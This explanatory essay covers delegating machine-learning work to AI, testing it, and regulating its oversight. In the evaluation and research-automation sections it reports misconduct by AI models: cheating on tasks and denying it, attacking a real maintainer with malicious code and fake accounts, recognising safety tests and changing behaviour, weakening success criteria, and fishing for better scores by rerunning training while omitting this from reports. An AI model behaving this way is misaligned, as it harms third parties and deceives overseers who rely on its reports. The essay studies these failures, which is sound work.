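A test has *construct validity* if it measures what people use it to measure. A benchmark called "reasoning" may partly measure memory, and a hospital test of "risk of death" may measure the risk under the treatment patients happened to get. In 2025 Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that many tested abilities whose definitions were missing or disputed. Only 16 percent used statistical methods to compare models, so readers often could not tell whether a small lead was due to chance.

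The conditions of a test also affect its result. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that letting agents use more computing power changed both their measured abilities and how fast the best models seemed to be improving. Someone has to decide how much computing power a test allows, and a low limit may make a dangerous model look harmless.

A model can also get a high score without doing the task as intended. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a UK AISI study cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit it when asked. An evaluator who looks only at the final score would count this as skill. Reading records of the models' actions can expose the cheating, but it takes much longer than counting passes.

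### Models that recognise a test

Language models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, unlike a hospital risk model, which can't distinguish a real patient from an invented one. This ability weakens the case for judging language models by behaviour alone. In Shen's terms, the model may still be the same function, but the test inputs differ from real ones in a way that changes its output.

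UK AISI faced this problem after a security incident in July 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

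During the incident, the model had described the people it was targeting as simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, therefore replayed the situation in a safe simulation and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was real. With more of this evidence, the model more often said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in every run. Asking a model what it should do is evidently a poor substitute for testing its behaviour.

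Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 behaved much better in the replays. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because its reasoning more often mentioned that it might be in a safety evaluation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it recognised the simulation too often for them to draw conclusions.

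OpenAI has the same difficulty with its own tests. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), the company says its newer models can often detect when they are being tested. A model may then give the answers evaluators expect instead of acting as it would in ordinary use.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat a model's bad behaviour as important evidence even if its output describes the situation as a simulation, partly because some models also produce such output in real use. Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because a model that recognised the test might act differently elsewhere. Evaluators can make tests more realistic and monitor the system once people are using it. They can also examine the model's internals, as Anthropic did in its experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising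 a test. That experiment required more than black-box access, but it also depended on running the model and observing its behaviour.

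## The case for handing steps of the pipeline to machines

The physician has forty hours, and every proposal so far would use some of them. Supporters of automation think people should spend their scarce time setting goals and limits, and let machines do the work that follows and most of the checking.

Skilled people are hard to find. *Fits and Starts* (Crisan and Fiore-Gartland, 2021) describes organisations with plenty of data but too few people who can analyse it, which is why many turned to AutoML. People are also inconsistent. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a second run of the review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

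*AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of AI agents for scientific research. It also argues that because machine work keeps getting cheaper while expert judgment stays scarce, experts should choose the questions and leave the rest to software.

### Searching for a pipeline

AutoML began as an attempt to automate two steps, choosing a model and tuning its settings. Developers soon found that tuning also depended on how the data was cleaned and which features were used, so they automated some of that work too.

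Suppose the hospital group's data scientist lists three ways to fill in missing values, four sets of features, five types of model and 20 settings for each type. That makes 1,200 possible pipelines. The software splits the 14,000 training patients into five parts and scores each pipeline:

score = average over the five parts of (error on that part after training on the other four)

Trying them all takes 6,000 training runs, or almost 17 hours at ten seconds each. Real tools have far more options, so many use *Bayesian optimisation*. A second, cheaper model looks at the results so far and predicts a range of possible errors for each untried pipeline. The software then tries the one with the highest value of:

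expected improvement = average of max(0, lowest error so far − possible error of the new pipeline)

If the lowest error so far is 0.20, an untried pipeline that will almost certainly score 0.19 has an expected improvement of 0.01. Another that is equally likely to score 0.14 or 0.28 has an expected improvement of 0.03, because a bad result only uses up one run and leaves the lowest error at 0.20. The software therefore tries the second pipeline first.

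In most tools, people fix the order of the steps and the software fills in each one. Other tools choose the steps as well. TPOT, an early example, evolves pipelines by keeping the best ones, changing them at random and combining their parts.

People control the search mainly through the score it optimizes. If 10 percent of patients die and the data scientist asks for the fewest wrong predictions, a model that predicts survival for everyone is already right 90 percent of the time. The search also can't detect that a feature is illegitimate. If the ward code is still in the table, the winning pipeline will probably exploit it well.

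Crisan and Fiore-Gartland interviewed 29 people whose organisations used AutoML or were considering it, and found that AutoML still required considerable human effort. Charts could have helped people check the software's work, but many interviewees made little use of them because good ones took too long to produce. The interviews predate language models that could write and run an analysis.

### From human comparisons to written principles

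No formula can score whether a chatbot's answer is helpful, so developers had people compare answers instead. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 human choices between pairs of video clips, which took less than an hour. For a language model, people see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A *reward model* then learns to give each answer a number, *r*, so that:

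P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

An answer that scores one point more than another should win about 73 percent of the time. Training adjusts the reward model until the choices people made are as probable as possible. The language model then practises on new questions, and its own training raises the average of:

*r*(answer) − *β* × log(probability of the answer now ÷ its probability before this training)

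The second term discourages the model from drifting into strange text that happens to score well, and developers set *β* to decide how strongly.

Collecting tens of thousands of human comparisons is slow, and a change of policy may mean collecting them again. In 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the human comparisons about harmful answers with a short list of written principles, which they called a constitution. A language model first criticised its own answers using a principle and rewrote them, and the researchers trained it on the rewritten versions. Next, a model read pairs of answers along with a principle and estimated the probability that each was better. The researchers trained the reward model on these probabilities, together with human comparisons about helpfulness.

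In 2023, Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google measured how much worse a model does when it is trained on AI comparisons instead of human ones. People preferred the summaries it wrote after training on AI comparisons to its earlier ones 71 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent after training on human comparisons. Anthropic published a constitution in 2026 and has Claude use it to rank possible answers for training.

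Having a model compare responses using written principles moves human control from thousands of small judgments to a text that anyone can read and dispute. But one badly worded principle can bias every comparison, whereas a careless human rater would affect only a few.

### AI graders and the human sample

Models can grade finished work. To learn how far to rely on a model's grades, people grade a random sample themselves and compare the results. OpenAI did this in 2025 for GDPval, a test built from tasks in 44 occupations. Its automatic grader agreed with human experts 66 percent of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 71 percent. For HealthBench, another OpenAI test from that year, GPT-4.1 judged whether medical answers met criteria that physicians had written. It matched physicians' verdicts better than the average physician did in five of seven subject areas.

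It is fair to compare an AI grader's agreement with a human to that of a second human, since even experts don't agree perfectly. But human mistakes partly cancel out across many graders, whereas one AI grader may make the same mistake thousands of times. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two answers and found that GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65 percent of the time. Graders also favoured longer answers, and later work found that some rated their own writing too highly. Showing each pair in both orders addresses only the order bias. In 2025 Yulai Zhao and colleagues found that AI graders often accepted an "answer" that contained only a colon or a stock opening such as "Thought process:".

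Newer automated graders have trouble with work that has no short correct answer. Sun and colleagues had some agents write scientific papers and others review them. One draft got high scores from reviewers built on several companies' models, though people found its abstract absurd from the first sentence. In November 2026 METR had models score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than humans, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

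A human-graded sample can also correct an AI grader's average. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues worked out the statistics in 2023 under the name *prediction-powered inference*:

corrected score = AI's average over everything + average of (human grade − AI grade) over the sample

Suppose the hospital group wants to know what share of 5,000 AI-written discharge summaries is acceptable. The AI grader passes 82 percent. The physician grades a random sample of 200, which takes almost seven hours at two minutes each, and passes 140. The AI grader passed 160 of the same 200, so the correction is −10 percentage points and the estimate falls to 72 percent.

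How much work the AI saves depends on how often it disagrees with the physician. With 40 disagreements in 200 summaries, the margin of error is about 6 points either way, hardly better than the physician's grades alone would give. An agreement rate of 80 percent therefore saves almost no human time if only the average is needed. An AI grader that disagreed on only 10 would cut the margin to about 3 points, and the physician would have to grade more than 700 summaries by hand to match that.

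### How well agents analyse data

AutoML searches among options that people have listed, whereas an AI agent can write its own code, look at the result and decide what to do next. *IDA-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) turned 25 data analyses published online into tasks. A language model played the client and revealed the human analyst's knowledge one step at a time. The three best agents, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini, matched or beat the human result on 40 percent of the tasks. Claude tended to press ahead and miss instructions, while Gemini asked for confirmation so often that routine data cleaning could take 30 exchanges.

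*AgentGym2* (Xi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes data analysis tasks in which agents must clean messy data before analysing it. GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 46 percent across all the benchmark's tasks, and most models did worse on data analysis than on the other kinds.

Developers have also concentrated on some steps and neglected others. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 systems. Most dealt with exploring data, drawing charts and building models, but few dealt with understanding the problem or monitoring a model in use. More than 90 percent had no explicit mechanism for trust or safety.

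Supporters answer that agents can check one another. In the system by Sun and colleagues, one agent produces a plan or a result, and another, which starts afresh and often runs on a different model, looks for faults in it. The system worked on projects in more than ten scientific fields without any human-written code. The checks caught many ordinary errors but missed some that a person would see at a glance. Videos from robotics experiments showed objects floating and grippers closing on empty air, and the agents accepted them as normal evidence. The system recorded all 1,280 of one robot's attempts as completed normally, although the robot never touched its target. In another case, a success rate jumped from zero to 100 percent because the system had quietly weakened its definition of success.

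Sun and colleagues list 22 kinds of failure. They say better instructions or more checking by agents can fix six of them without human help, while five need a person to keep watching. They did not measure how often each kind occurs. Those five are the most burdensome for the hospital group, because a physician who has to watch an agent all day saves no time. An agent might well plot the patients' temperatures, see two humps and continue without investigating them.

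### Two tests of original research

Research is a harder test of delegation because the agent must also decide what to try and when to stop. Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave them to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. One was about controlling the personas language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differs from the data previously given to a model for tables. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing them for a conference.

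The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. The agents had started with sensible ideas, many of them close to the authors' own, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents used less than half of their language-model budget.

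The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. But it listed the serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of three outside AI reviewers. Both papers were bad, so the study can't show whether the AI reviewers can tell good papers from bad ones or just reject everything.

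Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, most of the failures recurred.

The research group Epoch AI set a narrower task with a numerical score, described in Owen and Bye's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a better way of training language models. The researchers compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 percent after the researchers allowed for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

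Both write-ups suggested otherwise. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their reasoning showed they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5's report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both reports also presented borrowed ideas as new. Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant cheating of this kind, and their agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The difference may come from the task, since an agent trying to beat a single score can inflate it. Epoch AI's researchers still had to check each result themselves, which used up some of the time that delegation is supposed to save.

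### How fast the limits are falling

Defenders of delegation reply that such results are out of date almost as soon as they appear, and Owen and Bye themselves call progress "exceptionally fast". But GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 did not fully match the human method either, even though the method was probably in their training data.

Scores on several other tests have risen steeply. The first two rows below come from the summary page *AI R&D Automation*. The next two come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), which reports OpenAI's estimates of how often agents finish research tasks without human help.

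| Test | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench (reproducing published studies) | 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) |
| MLE-Bench (75 data-science competitions) | 16.9% (at launch) | 64.4% (February 2026) |
| OpenAI research tasks that take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
| OpenAI research tasks that take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) |
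| Remote Labor Index (freelance projects) | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) |

The Remote Labor Index, which includes data analysis, stood at 16.1 percent as recently as July, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). People working with AI have become faster too. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a training program. Those using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

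AI agents may be getting better even at noticing anomalies. Import AI describes a test in which agents study how heat moves through an unknown material, using a simulator that may be faulty. When the simulator left out real physics, such as a glued joint in the sample, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 coped reliably at their default settings.

Progress is less even than it appears in the table. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks in monitoring training runs, but at 25 percent of tasks in writing the code that runs finished models. Models do even worse on work without a checkable answer. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's tasks, and none met the standard it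 expects of an employee.

### Decisions that stay with people

The more people delegate, the fewer decisions they make, but those that remain affect more of the result.

| What people hand over | What machines then do | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing and tuning a model | Try thousands of pipelines | The label, the permitted features and the score |
| Comparing answers | Apply written principles to each pair | The principles, and whose judgment to check them against |
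| Grading | Grade every output | The criteria, the human sample and how much disagreement to accept |
| Analysis within a human plan | Write and run the code | The plan, and whether odd results need explaining |
| A whole project | Choose methods, run experiments and write the report | The question, the budget, the limits, and whether to believe and use the result |

The last row roughly describes what AI companies say they are moving towards. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction. People there still set priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has gone further and says humans now make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction.

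A percentage gives every decision equal weight. If an agent built the hospital group's model, it might make thousands of decisions about code and settings, while the physician might decide only that a death at home within 30 days counts as a death. Every score the agent then tried to improve would depend on the physician's decision.

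## The case for legal duties at every stage

The hospital group is free to use any of these methods, or none. Supporters of regulation doubt that developers will choose well if they can skip steps, because checking costs money now and patients rarely learn that nobody checked. They also doubt that one control point could be enough. Running the hospital model on newly arrived patients would expose the ward code but not the asthma pattern. Reading the model's curves would reveal that pattern, but not the deaths at home. Supporters therefore want a legal duty at each stage and someone accountable for meeting it.

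### From guidelines to law

The EU's approach grew out of the 2019 guidelines on trustworthy AI, which the European Commission asked 52 experts to write. The experts derived their seven requirements from four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability (people should be able to find out what a system is for and, as far as possible, why it reached a decision). They said developers should build the requirements into a system's design, organisations that use the system should make sure it meets them, and the people it affects should be able to insist on them. In one passage, they treated control points as partial substitutes for each other, saying that the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs.

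The AI Act, in force since August 2024, turned many of the voluntary guidelines into legal duties for *high-risk* systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit and medical devices. Most of the duties fall on the *provider*, which develops the system, and others fall on the *deployer*, which uses it. The hospital group would be both provider and deployer.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, so nobody can say whether they make systems safer. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For stand-alone systems, such as those that assess credit, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For systems in products that already have their own safety laws,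 the date is now 2 August 2028, according to a note above an online copy of *Article 15*. The hospital model would probably count as a medical device and get the later date, although the Act also lists emergency triage among the stand-alone uses.

### Data, documentation and instructions

The duties on data protect validity and fairness. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires the provider to have procedures covering where the data came from, how people labelled and cleaned it, and what it is supposed to measure. The provider must also look for gaps and harmful biases and take steps to correct them. The data must be sufficiently representative and suit the place where people will use the system. It must also be free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible", a qualification that the Commission's summary omits.

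The hospital group would have to write down what its label measures, which could help it notice that the label ignores deaths after discharge. But the makers of the program that Obermeyer and colleagues examined could have written down their assumption that costs stood for illness and still seen nothing wrong with it.

Checking for bias often requires sensitive data, such as patients' ethnicity, which EU privacy law restricts. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias, under strict safeguards. The Omnibus extended this permission to deployers and to other AI systems.

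*Article 11* is mainly about accountability. The provider must write technical documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what the documentation must contain, starting with the system's purpose, provider and version, and how it works with other software. This documentation goes to the authorities and bodies that check compliance, unlike the summary of a general-purpose model's training data, which is public. Smaller companies can use a simplified form.

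*Article 13* protects transparency by giving deployers a right to clear instructions. The provider must state how accurate the system was in tests, what could affect that accuracy, which risks are foreseeable and how people should oversee the system. "When appropriate", the instructions must also say how well the system works for particular groups. This wording gives a provider some room to leave out that its model predicts 90 percent of deaths in one group and 50 percent in another.

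*Article 13* requires that deployers be able to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately, but not that they be able to understand how the model works. A black box with good instructions could comply, so the rule is weaker than the one Rudin proposed.

### Oversight, accuracy and robustness

Under *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This duty protects health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to:

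- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse it;
- stop the system safely.

The provider can build safeguards into the system, tell the deployer which ones to set up, or do both. The European Commission's *Article 26* page adds that deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior doctor who may override the hospital model but has to defend every extra admission to a manager would have little real authority.

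For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could be especially harmful.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily check whether human oversight works. An inspector can confirm that a system has a stop button, but not whether a tired doctor would press it. Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already have similar but less specific rules on human involvement.

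The last of these duties, in the European Commission's *Article 15*, protects validity, robustness and security. A system must be accurate enough for its purpose throughout its life and withstand faults and attacks, such as *data poisoning*, in which someone plants harmful examples in the training data. The provider needs people to test the system before release and keep checking it afterwards. But the article requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so someone still has to decide whether catching 83 percent of deaths is enough. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in the article that technical standards could help to fix, but those standards are among the ones that are late.

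### NIST's voluntary framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, covers many of the same topics but is voluntary. It groups the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. In the hospital group, *governing* would mean the directors deciding who is accountable for the model and how much risk is acceptable. *Mapping* would mean working out what the model is for and whom it could harm. *Measuring* would include testing it on each group of patients, and *managing* would mean acting on the results, if necessary by not releasing the model.

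*Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Themes in AI Application Development* (Suksakul, Kittichaikoonkij and colleagues, 2026) notes that NIST does not present these actions as a checklist or require a fixed order. This makes the framework easy to adapt, but it doesn't specify who on a team may override the model, or on what evidence. NIST is now revising it. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for removing the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

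### Who answers for each stage

Project managers often divide duties with a *responsibility assignment matrix*, a table of people and stages. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) includes one with six roles and five groups of stages in its method for outside assessors. The cells are blank because responsibilities differ between systems.

The hospital group could fill it in like this:

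| Role | Problem and label | Data | Model | Testing | Use and monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders (hospital directors) | Answer for it | Stay informed | Stay informed | Answer for it | Answer for it |
| Designers (chest physician) | Does the work | Answers for it | Advises | Advises | Advises |
| Developers (data scientist) | Advises | Does the work | Does the work and answers for it | Advises | Advises |
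| Deployers (testing and IT staff) | Stay informed | Stay informed | Stay informed | Do the work | Do the work |
| End-users (ward doctors) | Advise | Advise | Stay informed | Advise | Do the work |
| Impacted communities (patients) | Advise | Stay informed | Stay informed | Advise | Advise |

Here "deployers" means the staff who test and install a system, whereas in the AI Act it means the organisation that uses it. Only one role answers for each stage, which makes it harder for people to assume that someone else is checking. The group's physician has a part in all five columns of the table, so forty hours of the physician's time would come to only eight per column.

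Kim and colleagues tried their method on two real systems. The first was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private company. The company's leaders wanted to show that they were doing something with AI, and nobody had properly consulted the employees who would use the tool. A designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for", and the company never put it into service. The second was a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. One of its users wanted to know how the model affected people's lives but had no way to find out.

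Kim and colleagues conclude that when resources are limited, outside assessment may be most valuable at the very beginning. They interviewed people about the two systems but did not examine the data or the models, so they mostly found problems that someone already knew about. This method might not have found the asthma pattern. The accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance services, helped fund the research.

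The study also offers some support for legal duties. One of the six outside experts could not "fathom any organization" they had worked with volunteering for this kind of assessment.

### Monitoring, assessing, deciding and intervening

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes overseeing a system in use as a continuous cycle of four steps. The overseer monitors the system, assesses the risk when something looks wrong, decides what to do and intervenes. Monitoring then resumes and includes checking what the intervention changed.

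One of their examples is software that looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist notices a mistake, judges that the patient is at risk, decides to overrule the software and corrects the report. Other people go through the same steps more slowly. A safety officer looks for trends across many scans, a committee may restrict the software to certain groups of patients, and the clinical lead can suspend it and notify the vendor.

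Gaube and colleagues therefore separate *real-time* oversight of single outputs from *systemic* oversight, which can lead to retraining or redesign, and *compliance* oversight, which enforces laws and contracts. One layer isn't enough. With the hospital model, a ward doctor who sees one patient at a time can't tell that it misses half the deaths in the smaller group, but someone who reviews six months of results can.

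The cycle can break down at any step. Overseers may not have the right information, or they may overlook or misread it. They may also lack the authority, skill or time to act. When the researchers applied their template to a hiring system, they found a risk that two overseers would each leave oversight to the other. The same risk could weaken the AI Act's two-person rule unless both people check the match independently.

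Some of these problems may get worse as AI improves. People are bad at watching a system for long periods when little goes wrong, and experts who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to oversee it. Gaube and colleagues add that real-time oversight may be infeasible when many AI agents interact. People might then have to set limits on the agents before releasing them.

### How teams share authority in practice

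Teams don't always follow the formal division of responsibility. Suksakul and colleagues interviewed eight AI experts and analysed diaries by two engineers who had built a customer-support chatbot. They found that people negotiated who had authority as they worked, often going beyond official roles. Authority depended on expertise, the task and how confident people were in the system's output.

The chatbot's first version drew its answers from manuals, which often differed from how support staff solved problems. The engineers rebuilt it around procedures written by people. They also gave support staff a web page for updating topics and recording questions the chatbot couldn't resolve. This gave staff with no technical role direct control over part of the system's behaviour. Checking outputs by hand took a lot of time, so teams did it selectively, especially when automatic scores conflicted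 with what they saw in practice.

This is a small study based on self-reports, and a support chatbot is much less dangerous than a medical model. Still, the study suggests that a responsibility matrix will soon be out of date unless someone keeps revising it.

### Green's criticism of oversight rules

A named overseer is also convenient to blame. In 2022 Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, reviewed 41 policies that called for human oversight of these algorithms. Green's first objection, based on experiments with people who use algorithmic advice, was that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them.

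Green also objected that the policies can do harm by making flawed systems seem acceptable. An agency can buy a dubious tool and answer its critics by pointing out that a human makes the final decision. If the tool then fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who followed its advice. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In the hospital group, if a doctor followed the model and sent an asthmatic patient home to die, the discharge form would have the doctor's signature on it but not the names of the people who approved the model.

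Green proposed *institutional oversight* instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and give evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Defenders of the AI Act can reply that it doesn't rely on the overseer alone. *Article 14* directs oversight especially at risks that persist after the provider has met the other requirements, so a hospital can't use a doctor's signature to excuse bad data. This answers the charge of shifting blame well, but only if authorities enforce the other duties, and much of the wording of those duties is still vague.

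Another reply is to keep human overseers but trust them less. In 2024 the legal scholar Johann Laux argued for "institutionalised distrust", under which overseers would have to justify their decisions, serve for limited periods and decide collectively. Gaube and colleagues, who include Laux, accept Green's warning that an overseer's presence alone can create an illusion of control. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and by that standard it can fail even when every oversight role is filled.

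Green's proposal also has limits. It is for public agencies, and a private bank has no obvious public body to approve its plans. Approval before adoption also can't deal with faults that appear later, such as those caused by a hospital changing its thermometers. But asking for evidence in advance would be useful anywhere. The hospital group could give its doctors a set of past cases, including some in which the model's advice was wrong, and count how often they overruled it. *Article 14* says that overseers should be able to "remain aware" of automation bias but does not require a trial like this.

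## Whether people find more faults when they can see inside

Plotting records, studying feature rankings and reading a model's curves are good uses of the physician's forty hours only if people notice the faults these reveal. Researchers can test this by planting a fault, showing people the data or the model, and counting how many find it.

Many studies measure whether people trust a system rather than whether they find its faults. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 21 experiments on how people respond to AI systems, and most of the experiments involved explanations. Fifteen measured how trustworthy people thought the model was. But in one experiment, people trusted a system about equally whether its explanations were real or empty placeholders, so a trust rating may not show whether people learned anything from the explanations.

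### A gorilla in the data

Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, gave students an invented dataset containing the body mass index of 1,786 people and the number of steps each had taken on one day. Plotted against each other, the two variables formed a picture of a gorilla waving. Some students were given three hypotheses to test, such as whether men and women differed in average steps, and were also asked what else they could conclude. The others were given no hypotheses and were asked only, "What do you conclude from the dataset?"

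The analysis included 33 students. Of the 14 without hypotheses, 9 (64 percent) found the gorilla, compared with 5 of the 19 with hypotheses (26 percent). Yanai and Lercher describe the first group as almost five times more likely to find it, but that figure is the odds ratio (4.8, P = 0.034). The share of students who found it was about two and a half times as high in the group without hypotheses.

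The evidence is weaker than the P value suggests. *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX*, by Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau on Bayesian Spectacles, reanalysed the counts and found that they were 5.88 times as probable if hypotheses make people miss the gorilla as they would be if hypotheses have no effect. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should now be about 85 percent sure of the effect. If the analysis also allows for the possibility that hypotheses help people see the gorilla, the ratio falls to 3.0 and that confidence falls to 75 percent.

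Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021), in *The data-hypothesis relationship*, object that nobody explores data without expectations, and that a gorilla has nothing to do with health. The second point is only partly right, since a gorilla in the step counts shows that somebody made them up. They also describe a study in which researchers put a gorilla into lung scans and asked radiologists to look for small growths. The gorilla was 48 times the size of a growth, but 83 percent of the radiologists missed it. Felin and colleagues think the radiologists would have found it if asked to look for anything unusual.

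*Data Guards* (2024) cites the students' results as evidence about noticing faults in data. But many of the students with hypotheses never drew the plot, because they could answer their questions without it. The results therefore mostly show whether people plot their data, and much less whether they notice faults in a plot they have drawn.

### Pricing apartments with a readable formula

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people catch a model's mistakes more often when they can see inside it. In four experiments, 3,800 online workers estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Some could see its weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features or eight, but both versions nearly always made the same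 predictions for the test apartments, so differences between the groups came from how much of the model people could see.

The formula did not account for how many bathrooms an apartment should have, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms far too high. In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing its predictions. Yet people who could see the weights corrected the inflated price less than those who could not. The same happened in a second experiment, where the researchers lowered the prices to typical American levels.

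The other two experiments suggest why. In one, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the weights were no worse at correcting its mistakes. In the other, people who saw the weights again did worse, but the difference essentially disappeared among participants who got a message in red saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights gave people so much to take in that they overlooked the odd apartment.

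The participants were members of the public using one simple formula, and doctors or data scientists might do better. They were also checking single predictions, as a doctor on a ward does, rather than inspecting a model before its release. Seeing the weights hindered them in pricing apartments, but it helped the researchers look for weaknesses in the model. The researchers saw the large weight on bathrooms and used it to choose apartments that the formula would get wrong, which they say would have been harder with a black box.

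### Data scientists reading charts

Professionals also miss faults. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that used 1994 census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Six worked with the curves of an additive model and five with SHAP charts of a black box. The researchers had built six problems into the exercise and asked a question about each.

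| Problem | What the question was about | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Age replaced by the average, 38, for a tenth of the high earners | Age and income | 4 of 11 |
| The same type of employer listed under three names | Employer and income | 1 of 11 |
| Education recorded in two columns | Education and income | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary ranges | Hours and income | 3 of 11 |
| Data from 1994 | Whether the model would work today | 10 of 11 |
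| Only 20 wrong predictions to learn from | How to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

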